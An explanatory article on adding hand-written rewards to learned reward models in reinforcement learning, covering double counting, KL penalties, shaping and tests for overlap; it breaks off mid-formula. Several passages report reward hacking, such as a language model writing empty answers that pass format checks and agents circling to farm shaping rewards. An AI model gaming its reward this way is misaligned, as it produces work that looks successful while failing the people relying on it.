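# Adding hand-written rewards to learned reward models without counting a component twice

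## The two kinds of reward and why they are combined

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system follows a policy, which assigns a probability to each action open to it: a set of joint commands for a robot, a response to a prompt for a language model. After each action a reward function returns a number, the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards the actions that earned more. Some actions pay off only later, so the algorithm maximises the return, which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, a paper on teaching four-legged robots to walk, define as

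$$R = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r(s_k, a_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $a_k$ is the action. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a language model receives a single score at the end of its response, its return equals that score.

The reward is the algorithm's only evidence of what people want, so a great deal depends on where it comes from. A designer can write a formula, a program or a set of rules, called a hand-written reward (papers also call it a proxy reward or a prior reward). The designer can also collect people's choices between pairs of behaviours and train a model to predict those choices, called a learned reward model. Many systems now use both, usually by adding them. This can give whatever the hand-written reward measures more weight than anyone intended if people's choices already reflect it.

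### Rewards written as code

The obvious hand-written reward for a robot arm is based on distance. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) adds the distance from gripper to object to the distance from object to target, and uses the negative of that sum as the reward. A gripper 0.3 metres from a block that is 0.5 metres from its target scores −0.8, and the score rises towards 0 as the gripper reaches the block and moves it to the target.

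For code, the natural choice is unit tests, small programs that check the output on known inputs. The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two common versions of this reward: 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, or partial credit in proportion to the tests passed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOOSTAPR* that a bug fix that passes 99% of the tests gets the same all-or-nothing reward as a garbled one.

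A length penalty is a third example. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one used to train LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan. The researchers first measured the average length of the untrained model's successful answers to a prompt. An answer shorter than that average gets a length reward of 1. Above the average, the reward falls quadratically, so a slightly longer answer loses little reward and a much longer one loses a lot.

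Each thing that a reward measures is a component, and hand-written rewards tend to accumulate them. The expert-designed walking reward that Chen and colleagues used as a benchmark has ten, and someone had to choose a weight for each. The weights include 1.0 for matching the commanded speed, −2.0 for bouncing up and down, −10 for pushing a joint past its limit, and −0.00000025 for joint acceleration.

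*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on training language models, lists the advantages of using a program to score answers: it returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, can't be swayed by flattery, and lets a developer work out in advance what the training will encourage. But a program is reliable only about what it checks. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, trained a model for the company T-Tech on automatic checks of whether it had followed formatting and similar instructions. The model soon learned to write minimal, empty answers that passed. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a tutorial, describes a milder case in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained only on rules, got good at reasoning but mixed languages in its answers. Its developers added preference-based training at a later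 stage to fix this. Rules can also reject good answers, since there may be many equivalent ways to write a correct one.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

To train a reward model, developers show a person two behaviours, A and B, and ask which is better. They do this many times. Then they fit a model that gives each behaviour a score $r$, almost always under the Bradley–Terry assumption, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

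$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers A. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. In robotics, A and B are usually short clips of movement, and $r(A)$ is the sum of the rewards for the steps in clip A.

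Fitting means choosing the model's parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible. With $y = 1$ if the person chose A and $y = 0$ if they chose B, the cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

$$L = -\big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1 - y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

and training minimises its average over the data. Suppose the model scores A one point above B, so that it predicts A with probability 0.73. If the person did choose A, the loss is 0.31. If they chose B, it is 1.31, and the next update narrows the gap.

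Two consequences of this set-up matter a good deal once a hand-written reward enters the picture.

Adding a constant to every score does not change how well the scores fit the data, because the formula contains only the difference $r(A) - r(B)$. Scores of 3 and 1 fit exactly as well as 103 and 101, so a learned score of 2.4 means nothing on its own. For a language model, anything that depends only on the prompt also cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. For robots, a constant added to every step cancels only if both clips have the same number of steps. Li and colleagues wanted scores that meant something in absolute terms, so they added a second term to the loss that pulls each score towards a target computed from test results. Their comparisons also came from test results, not from people.

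The other is that, although the zero point is arbitrary, the unit is not. Doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities, and the data can contradict them. If people choose A over B a fraction $p$ of the time, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the gap directly encodes how consistently people choose:

| Gap in learned reward | Share of people (or of repeated choices) favouring the higher-scored behaviour |
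| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

The scale of a learned reward comes from the preference data, so it depends on how consistent the raters are. Careless raters shrink the gap between two rewards because their choices look closer to coin flips, and if raters are unanimous, the loss keeps widening the gap until some limit in the model stops it. A hand-written reward has whatever unit its author chose. For example, if two arm movements end 0.2 and 0.5 metres from the goal, their rewards differ by 0.3 if the author worked in metres and by 30 if the author worked in centimetres. If these rewards were read as Bradley–Terry scores, the first gap would imply a 57% preference and the second near-certainty, though neither figure is based on human choices.

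Adding a learned reward to a distance is meaningful only once someone has chosen how to scale one relative to the other. Cao and colleagues limited their learned reward to the range from −1 to 1, then brought the hand-written reward to about the same size by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Bai and colleagues instead rescaled the learned scores linearly to the range from 0 to 1 to match their hand-written ones. This is convenient, but a gap of 1 between two rescaled scores no longer means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring option is preferred.

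### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Both kinds of reward only approximate what people want, and training algorithms are good at finding where the reward differs from it. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the training reward while doing badly on what people wanted. The empty answers at T-Tech are an example. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes another, in which cars rewarded for the average speed of traffic may learn to block the on-ramps so that nobody can join the motorway and slow it down.

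Learned reward models have weaknesses too, and a well-known one is favoring long answers. When Tsymboi and colleagues retrained their reward model with internal preference data, the language model trained with it wrote answers averaging 362 tokens (word fragments), compared with 286 under the general-purpose reward model. It also scored slightly lower on their in-house test, 68.6 against 70.7. They suspected that the reward model had picked up superficial stylistic habits from the new data.

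The standard brake is the KL penalty. The developers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the trained policy $\pi$ for moving its probabilities away from the copy's. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

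where the average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the price. The policy that does best on this objective has a simple form: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A constant shift in the reward cancels here as well. Scale very much does not. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1 between two responses multiplies the odds between them by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A preference that 27% of raters would have disputed turns into something close to a rule, and any mistake in a component's weight grows in the same way.

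How much a KL penalty helps also depends on how good the reference policy is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that it can work well for language models, where the starting policy is decent, and they study control problems where no such policy exists.

### Why use both

The most practical reason to combine the two rewards is that learning from preferences alone takes many comparisons. In the simulated robot-arm tests of Cao and colleagues, the usual schedule is 50 comparisons every 5,000 training steps, or 5,000 comparisons over a run, all answered by a script. When the researchers cut each batch from 50 comparisons to 5, the success rate of PEBBLE, a widely used method that learns only from preferences, fell below 60%. With volunteers doing the labelling, their budget was 400 comparisons in total. A distance formula needs no labelling and can steer the arm towards the object from the first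 step, before any comparisons have been made.

Precision is another reason to combine them. If a program can run the tests, it makes little sense to have a model guess from people's choices whether the code works. But people can judge things that nobody knows how to write down, such as whether an explanation is clear or a gait looks natural. Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that combining an answer checker with a reward model beat using either alone on mathematical reasoning, where one might have expected the checker to be enough. However, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most developers who train on unit tests leave the learned model out.

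"Using both" can mean several things. A developer can split them by task, as the makers of the language model Step 3.5 Flash did: *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a learned preference model for tasks without a checkable answer. DeepSeek split them by training stage. Or both scores can go to the same response, which is where overlap between them is hardest to avoid. *AutoRule* (2025) puts the whole arrangement in one line:

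$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{rules}} + r_{\text{learned}} - \beta \, \text{KL}$$

where $r_{\text{rules}}$ is the fraction of a list of written rules that the response satisfies, as graded by a language model.

### Two pipelines that add them

Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LAPP*, trained four-legged robots and pairs of robotic hands on the sum $r = \beta r_p + r_E$. Here $r_E$ is a hand-written reward taken from earlier expert work, $r_p$ is a learned preference reward, and $\beta$ is an ordinary weight, unrelated to the KL penalty. The comparisons came from a language model, GPT-4o mini, which read the recorded states of two trajectories and picked the better one. (The team also assumed that 15% of its answers were random, so in their model a gap of 1 stands for about 70% agreement.)

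Adding the learned reward to the hand-written one raised success from 92% to 99% at pouring from a kettle and from 91% to 97% at passing a ball between hands. A simulated robot attempting a backflip reached an average maximum rotation of only 49 degrees with the hand-written reward alone, but completed the full rotation and landed when trained with both. The team also ran trained policies on a physical robot.

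Jian and colleagues chose the relative weight of the two rewards, $\beta$, by hand. They set it to 1 everywhere except in the backflip, where they used 50 because some terms of the hand-written reward were so large that the preferences would otherwise have had little effect. They also wrote the main objectives of the hand-written reward, such as following speed commands, into the instructions for the language model that did the comparing. Speed tracking could therefore be counted twice in the total, once through the hand-written reward and again through the preferences.

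For LongCat-Flash, the language-model counterpart, Bai and colleagues gave each response to a general writing task three scores: the length reward, a learned preference score meant to capture qualities such as fluency and coherence, and a rubric score from grading the response against written criteria one at a time. They observed that the preference score can correlate with both of the others, and warned that summing overlapping rewards can count the same variation twice.

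## How simple addition counts a component twice

Suppose a learned reward model gives some component $x$ the weight $b$, and call the rest of its score $g$. A designer who cares about $x$ then adds $w \cdot x$ by hand. The policy trains on

$$r_{\text{total}} = (b x + g) + w x = (b + w)\,x + g$$

so the effective weight of $x$ is $b + w$. If the designer picked $w$ as the full value of $x$, the learned model's $b$ comes on top of it. This is double counting: the hand-written reward gives a component weight that the learned model already gives it. Neither reward has to be wrong for this to happen. If people care about $x$, even a perfect model of their preferences leads to it, because a perfect model gives $x$ exactly the weight that people do.

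Suppose a user asks for some code. Let $x$ be 1 if the answer passes a program's check and 0 if it fails (in this section $x$ no longer stands for the prompt), and let $q$ be the quality that only people can judge, such as readability. The true value of an answer is $x + q$. Response A passes the check but is hard to read, with $x = 1$ and $q = 0.2$, so its value is 1.2. Response B fails the check but is otherwise much better, with $x = 0$ and $q = 1.5$, so its value is 1.5. B is better by 0.3, so under the Bradley–Terry model about 57% of people prefer it.

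Suppose the reward model has learned $x + q$ perfectly and the designer adds $1 \cdot x$. A now scores 2.2 and B still scores 1.5, so A leads by 0.7. Under a Bradley–Terry model, that lead corresponds to a 67% preference for A, although the labellers' preferences haven't changed.

Passing the check is worth one unit of quality in the true reward but two in the sum. The sum therefore reverses the order of any pair in which the failing response is better in quality by between 1 and 2 units, such as A and B, which differ by 1.3. Pairs outside that range keep their order, so a developer who spot-checks only the obvious cases will see nothing wrong. Averaging the two rewards doesn't help, because the average is $x + 0.5q$, in which passing the check is still worth two units of quality.

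The same arithmetic applies to the *AutoRule* sum, which gives each of its $K$ rules a hand-written weight of $1/K$. If the learned model already gives rule $i$ the weight $b_i$, the rule's total weight is $b_i + 1/K$. With 20 rules, the extra weight is only 0.05 per rule, but a response that satisfies all of them gains a full point over one that satisfies none.

Simple addition goes wrong because each part is developed without accounting for the other, not because the parts are summed. Cao and colleagues also add the two parts, but they fit the learned part with the hand-written part already in place, so the learned part only has to supply what is missing.

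### The effect on the trained policy

The previous section gave the form of the best policy under a KL penalty. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, derives it in a few lines. Fix the prompt, add a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative for each response $y$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1 \right) + \lambda = 0$$

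Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ times a constant that is the same for every response. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies this as the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that control theorists arrived at it in the 2000s.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes the constant:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \; e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

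Because the reward is in an exponent, adding $w \cdot x$ to it multiplies the odds of a passing response against a failing one by $e^{w/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the check's proper weight of 1 gives a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4. Counting the check twice gives $e^4$, or 54.6. If the reference policy passes the check half the time, and quality is unrelated to passing, the best policy should pass 88% of the time. Double counting raises this to 98% and removes most of the answers like B.

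The table compares A and B for several values of $w$, still with $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference policy that assigns A and B equal probability.

| Added weight $w$ | A's lead over B | Factor on the odds from passing the check | Probability of A when choosing between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.3 | 7.4 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 13.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 54.6 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 403 | 97% |

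A weaker KL penalty makes the shift larger. At $\beta = 0.1$, adding $1 \cdot x$ raises A from 5% to 99.9%. These figures are for the best possible policy. Training usually stops short of it, so the actual shift may be smaller.

### When the extra weight is harmless, and what resembles it

If the learned model gives $x$ no weight, then $b = 0$ and the effective weight is the $w$ the designer chose. Addition is also fine if the designer knows about $b$ and wants more weight on $x$. A company might decide that a failed security check should count twice as much as its labellers think it should, and adding $w \cdot x$ is a reasonable way to do that.

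Doubling the whole reward turns $x + q$ into $2x + 2q$, so a unit of $x$ still trades for a unit of $q$, and B's lead over A grows from 0.3 to 0.6. Without a KL penalty, the best policy stays the same. With one, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the odds in favour of B rise from 1.8 to 3.3. A developer can undo this by doubling $\beta$, but that doesn't work when only one component has doubled.

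The next table separates double counting from three situations that people could easily mistake for it.

| Situation | Learned weight $b$ | Added weight $w$ | Effective weight | Intended weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double counting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hand-written weight too high | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Deliberate emphasis | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Conflict | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

All else being equal, the first three rows lead to the same policy, so nobody can tell them apart from the policy's behaviour. Telling them apart takes both an estimate of $b$, which requires the tests in the next section, and a statement of what the designer wanted.

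If a hand-written weight is simply too high, the designer can lower it without knowing anything about the learned model. Jian and colleagues faced this kind of scale problem with the backflip, where large hand-written terms would have overwhelmed the preferences. Lowering $w$ can also correct double counting, but the right value of $w$ then depends on $b$. If the developers retrain the reward model on new comparisons and $b$ rises from 0.2 to 1, a weight they tuned carefully against the old model becomes too large.

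Two signals conflict when one rewards a component and the other penalises it. The usual case is a reward model that has come to favour long answers, combined with a hand-written length penalty. The weights partly cancel, and someone has to decide which signal is right about length. Responses A and B don't show a conflict, because people in the example also want code that passes the check. They prefer B, although the check favours A, because they want B's quality more.

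### Overlap when labellers ignore the component

Labellers can be told to ignore $x$, since a program will handle it, and judge only $q$. Even if they manage this, the learned reward may not be $q$ alone, because the reward model is trained on the text of two responses and a label, with no direct measure of quality. It will use whatever in the text predicts the label.

Suppose that responses in the training data that pass the check are also better written, by 0.6 on average, and that the model has no better predictor of writing quality. The model will then use the check as a proxy for good writing and give $x$ a weight of roughly 0.6 (somewhat less in a Bradley–Terry fit, because the quality it can't detect acts like label noise). The designer, believing that the learned model gives the check no weight, adds $1 \cdot x$ and gets an effective weight of about 1.6.

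For responses like those in the training data, 1.6 is the best available estimate of what passing is worth, because passing is worth 1 in itself and signals another 0.6 of quality. This estimate can become wrong during reinforcement learning, which rewards any way of passing the check. Once the policy finds answers that pass without being better written, they still receive 1.6 for passing, though they are worth only 1 more than a failing answer of the same quality.

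The size of a stand-in weight can also be arbitrary. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) points out that when a model explains a reward as a sum of contributions, and several inputs predict the same part of the reward, the fit doesn't determine which of them gets the credit. Similarly, if passing code always comes with tidy comments in the data, a reward model fits equally well with a weight of 0.6 on passing, 0.6 on comments, or 0.3 on each. Two models trained on the same comparisons could therefore double count the check by different amounts.

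Two scores can overlap like this even if they are meant to grade different things. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) grades a language model's reasoning against a checklist and its final response with a separate score. Much of the checklist score can be predicted from the response score, so the method subtracts a multiple of the response score from the checklist score before adding what remains.

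### Potential-based shaping

So far each response has received one score, but a robot or a game-playing program collects reward at every step. Designers have long added small hand-written rewards to these to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. A well-known theory explains when this is safe.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on that theory, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. The designer then adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back costs 1, so the bicycle can go forward and back forever, gaining a point each time. Similarly, in a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

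The remedy is to charge for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add only the change in potential from one state to the next:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the bicycle, suppose the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and $\gamma = 1$. Forward steps still earn 2, but backward steps now earn $-4$, so a trip forward and back earns $-2$, as it did before the designer added anything. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel, and if the final potential is 0, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. No action can change this sum, so every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

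Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that an added reward of any other form can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, as in the case of complete duplication above, doesn't change which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

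Many algorithms keep a running estimate of the return each action will bring. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as starting those estimates at different values. This helps explain the guarantee, because the shaping changes where learning starts without changing the goal.

A potential can therefore guide an arm towards a block, but it can't make touching the block worth more in the end. If a language model's whole response counts as one step, any potential-based bonus is the same for responses A and B, because both start from the same prompt and finish the episode. Someone who wants $x$ to count in its own right has to add it in a form the theorem does not cover.

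The protection from potential-based shaping is worth having when the hand-written reward is only a hint. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms hardly sped up learning, but they were much less sensitive to scaling than the ordinary ones.

### Learned rewards that already include the future

People comparing two short clips of a robot may not be adding up the reward in each clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a task in which the robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start in the same place and last two steps, so both total −2, but the robot moves toward the goal in one and away from it in the other. Nearly anyone would prefer the first clip because it leaves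 the robot closer to the goal.

A standard way to express this is the optimal advantage, the amount by which an action falls short of the best one available once all later rewards are included:

$$A^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') \,\big] - V^*(s)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the return from state $s$ if the robot acts perfectly from then on. The best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one. In the example, the clip that heads for the goal has a total advantage of 0 and the other has −4. Knox and colleagues show that if people choose by advantage, the usual Bradley–Terry training learns an approximation of $A^*$, although the result is called a reward.

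Used alone, an exact $A^*$ is a perfectly good reward. The formula is just $r$ plus potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, so the best policies stay the same. But suppose the true reward has two parts, $r = r_1 + r_2$, and a designer adds $w\, r_1$ at each step. On average over the next state, the total is

$$A^* + w\, r_1 = (1 + w)\, r_1 + r_2 + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The last two terms are shaping and don't affect which policy is best. The remaining terms give $r_1$ a weight of $1 + w$, which is the double count from the start of this section. It is harder to notice here because the learned score may include credit for $r_1$ long before $r_1$ arrives, so the score at a given step may look nothing like $r_1$ at that step.

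The Key-to-Door task, which Raposo and colleagues used, shows the delay. A player can pick up a key, then spends 60 steps in a room of apples worth 1 point each, and at the end can open a door for 5 points if it has the key. If the task is changed so that fetching the key means missing seven apples, the player should leave the key alone, because fetching it has an advantage of 5 − 7 = −2. If a designer then adds the door's 5 points to a learned reward that equals the advantage, the door counts as 10 points, and fetching the key scores +3 against 0 for ignoring it.

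In the original task, Raposo and colleagues faced the same problem by design. They trained a network to estimate how much each state contributes to later reward, $c(s_t)$, and added that to the reward from the game:

$$\tilde r_t = \alpha\, c(s_t) + \beta\, r_t$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are ordinary weights. No human preferences are involved. Both terms come from the game's own reward, so they are bound to overlap. In a supplement, the researchers point out that the sum may "double count" reward: the network credits a state for a reward that follows, and ordinary reinforcement learning then passes the same reward back to the same state.

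They did not find this a problem in practice, which they attribute to the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, the door's 5 points are worth less than 0.01 point at the key, 60 steps earlier, so almost nothing is counted twice. At 0.99 they would be worth about 2.7 points, and a reward that arrives soon after the credited state would count nearly twice at either setting. The team did use 0.99 for the Atari game Skiing, where they got the best results with $\beta = 0$, which leaves the game's reward out of the sum. This setting removes double counting, though they don't say that was the reason for the results.

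It is less clear how often learned rewards behave like advantages. In earlier work, Knox and several of the same co-authors found that the advantage explained a set of human choices better than the total reward in each clip did. But the 2024 experiments used computer-generated preferences in small grid worlds, and Knox and colleagues don't think the advantage describes all human preferences. The two accounts also predict the same preferences if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. A comparison of two complete answers to one prompt meets these conditions if nothing follows the answer, so this form of double counting matters mainly for short clips and for single turns in a longer conversation.

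Errors in a learned advantage can cause the same circling as in the bicycle example. If the learned scores around a loop add up to more than zero, a policy that maximises their sum will circle forever. Across 1,080 training runs, Knox and colleagues found that the sign of the highest-scoring loop's total was a good predictor of when performance would suffer. With exact advantages, no loop can have a positive total, but adding a hand-written bonus to each step can make one positive.

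### Early comparisons of ways to add human feedback

Knox and Stone (2010) ran some of the first careful experiments on combining the two signals, in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. A trainer watched a program play Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, and gave positive or negative feedback on its actions. The program used this feedback to learn a model $\hat H(s,a)$ of how much the trainer would approve of each action. The task had its own reward of −1 for every step before the car reached the top. Knox and Stone then tried eight ways of using $\hat H$ to help an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, with feedback models from two trainers.

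One of the eight methods was simple addition, with a weight on $\hat H$ that shrank by 2% after each episode. Another, later called action biasing, left the reward unchanged and added the weighted $\hat H$ to each action's estimated value only when the agent chose an action. Action biasing earned the most reward over 500 episodes with both trainers' models. Simple addition also did fairly well, and outperformed the algorithm alone. A method that turned $\hat H$ into a potential had the least influence of the eight. Knox and Stone suggest this was because the feedback mostly showed which action was better in a given state, while a potential can only represent which states are better.

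Knox and Stone (2012) followed up in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* by testing the four most successful methods on both Mountain Car and a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. Action biasing again did well on both tasks, as did a method that sometimes let $\hat H$ choose the action. Adding $\hat H$ to the reward helped in Mountain Car but made no significant difference in pole balancing, even at the best weight they tried. The fourth method, which used $\hat H$ both to choose actions and to update their estimated values, performed better than adding $\hat H$ to the reward but worse than the other two. Methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they interfered with learning from the task reward.

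Their account of human feedback suggests why. They argue that a trainer approves of an action with its long-term effects in mind, so $\hat H$ is closer to the action's value, which includes future rewards, than to a reward for one step. If $\hat H$ is added to the reward, the algorithm sums those judgements over every later step. In Mountain Car, an approval of 1 with a weight of 1 cancels the step's reward of −1, so an agent that keeps earning approval loses no reward by taking longer to reach the goal. Action biasing uses each judgement once, for the choice it was about.

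The experiments are only indirect evidence about double counting, since Knox and Stone never varied how much the two signals overlapped. They also treated the task reward as the definition of success and let the human model's influence fade out, so any extra weight from addition was temporary. Systems that now combine coded rewards with learned preferences usually keep the weights fixed for the whole run.

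## Checking for overlap before combining

A developer with a trained reward model and a hand-written component $x$ can measure how much the two overlap before any reinforcement learning. The checks that need no new data are a sensible place to start.

### The instructions and the labelled pairs

If the labelling instructions name the component, as Jian and colleagues' instructions did with speed tracking, the learned model very probably rewards it already. If the instructions tell labellers to ignore the component, the developer should record that, because it changes how to interpret the preference regression described below.

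Labellers often respond to things their instructions don't mention, so the developer should also run the hand-written check on both responses in every pair and count how often both pass, both fail, only the preferred response passes, or only the rejected one passes. Pairs in which both pass or both fail contain no direct evidence about $x$. If nearly all pairs are like this, any weight the model gives $x$ came from something other than direct comparisons of responses that differ on the check.

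A comment on the blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* gives counts of web addresses in hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. A web address appeared only in the preferred response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected response in 940. The reward model studied in the post, which was trained on this data, scored made-up web addresses below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Adding a rule against invented links to that model would penalise them twice.

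However, how often people chose responses with a feature may not match the weight they gave the feature itself, because other qualities can accompany it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counted features in 2,500 response pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.64. But responses with lists may also be longer or more thorough, so some of the gap may come from those qualities.

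### Editing one component at a time

The cleaner test is to edit responses so that only $x$ changes, then score both versions of each. The average difference in score is the learned model's weight on $x$. In the coding example, one could make a passing program fail by changing a "less than" to "less than or equal to". If the model has learned $x + q$, the score should drop by 1.

The hard part is changing only one feature of the text. A language model asked to do this can change others too, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE*. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the opening vowel affected a reward model's score. It should have had no effect. One review scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. The vowel seemed to lower the score by 2 points, but the language model had also fixed the spelling.

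The remedy is to rewrite twice. The second rewrite restored the opening vowel but kept the clean spelling, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 0. The method works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of $x$. Two rewrites of 25,000 reviews cost only about $60. On several leading reward models, the method gave much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses did.

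Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method on five features and also had three people judge each of 100 edited pairs per feature. The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the list-formatting pairs, but on more than half of the jargon pairs. A hand-written bonus for lists would therefore double count a feature the models already reward roughly as people do, while a penalty on jargon would offset a learned reward that doesn't match people's preferences.

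Testing components one by one can miss overlap among them. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program to delete only the formatting from responses. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the average score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum, because either kind of formatting alone earned most of the reward for having both. A developer who tested only list markers would have concluded that the reward model barely rewarded them.

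An edit can also show no effect even when the rewards overlap. Suppose a reward model can't detect whether code runs, but gives higher scores to passing code because its comments tend to be tidy. Breaking the program while leaving the comments unchanged won't change the score, so this overlap can be found only by looking at unedited responses.

### Regressing learned scores on features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for the 160,800 pairs in hh-rlhf. They compared two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one from before training on this dataset and one from after. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 yes-or-no features: helpfulness and harmlessness, which the dataset's makers wanted to teach, and 17 others, such as eloquence and a positive tone. The researchers then fitted

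$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau \, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two responses to prompt $i$ have in common. They call $\beta_\tau$ the feature imprint. It is the difference in score between texts with and without the feature when all the other listed features are the same.

Training on hh-rlhf raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where the final model's scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. Someone planning to add a harmlessness rule worth 2 points would learn that the model already rewards harmlessness by about that much. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The 1.40 was there before the model trained on hh-rlhf, so nobody could have found it by reading that dataset's instructions.

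An imprint describes what the reward model scores highly, which can differ from what people preferred. The final model still gave the higher score to the response people had rejected in 26% of pairs. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's feature labels also changed when other models did the labelling. A hand-written component doesn't need a model to label it, because its own code computes $x$, but the other features in the regression still do.

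The coefficient on $x$ also depends on which other features are in the regression. It leaves out the model's reward for tidy comments if they are included as a feature. Otherwise, it includes the reward for whatever tends to come with passing, which an edit would miss. Both numbers are useful, but the broader one may better predict the effects of training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built reward models that gave more or less reward for chosen kinds of formatting and trained a small language model against each, with every forecast fixed in advance. They compared forecasts based on deletions with forecasts based on covariance, meaning how closely each feature moved with the change in reward across responses to the same prompt. In the six of eight reward models where length did not run out of control, covariance explained 82% of the change in behaviour after 200 steps, while deletions explained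 50%. Nearly all of the difference was in length.

Adding $w \cdot x$ to the reward should at first make the policy produce more of any feature that correlates with passing, in proportion to $w$ times the feature's covariance with $x$. About 16 sampled responses per prompt are enough to compute this covariance.

### Estimating the weight that is still missing

None of the tests so far gives the number a developer needs, which is how much of $x$ to add. For that, take comparisons that the reward model did not train on and fit

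$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(a\,\Delta R + b\,\Delta x)$$

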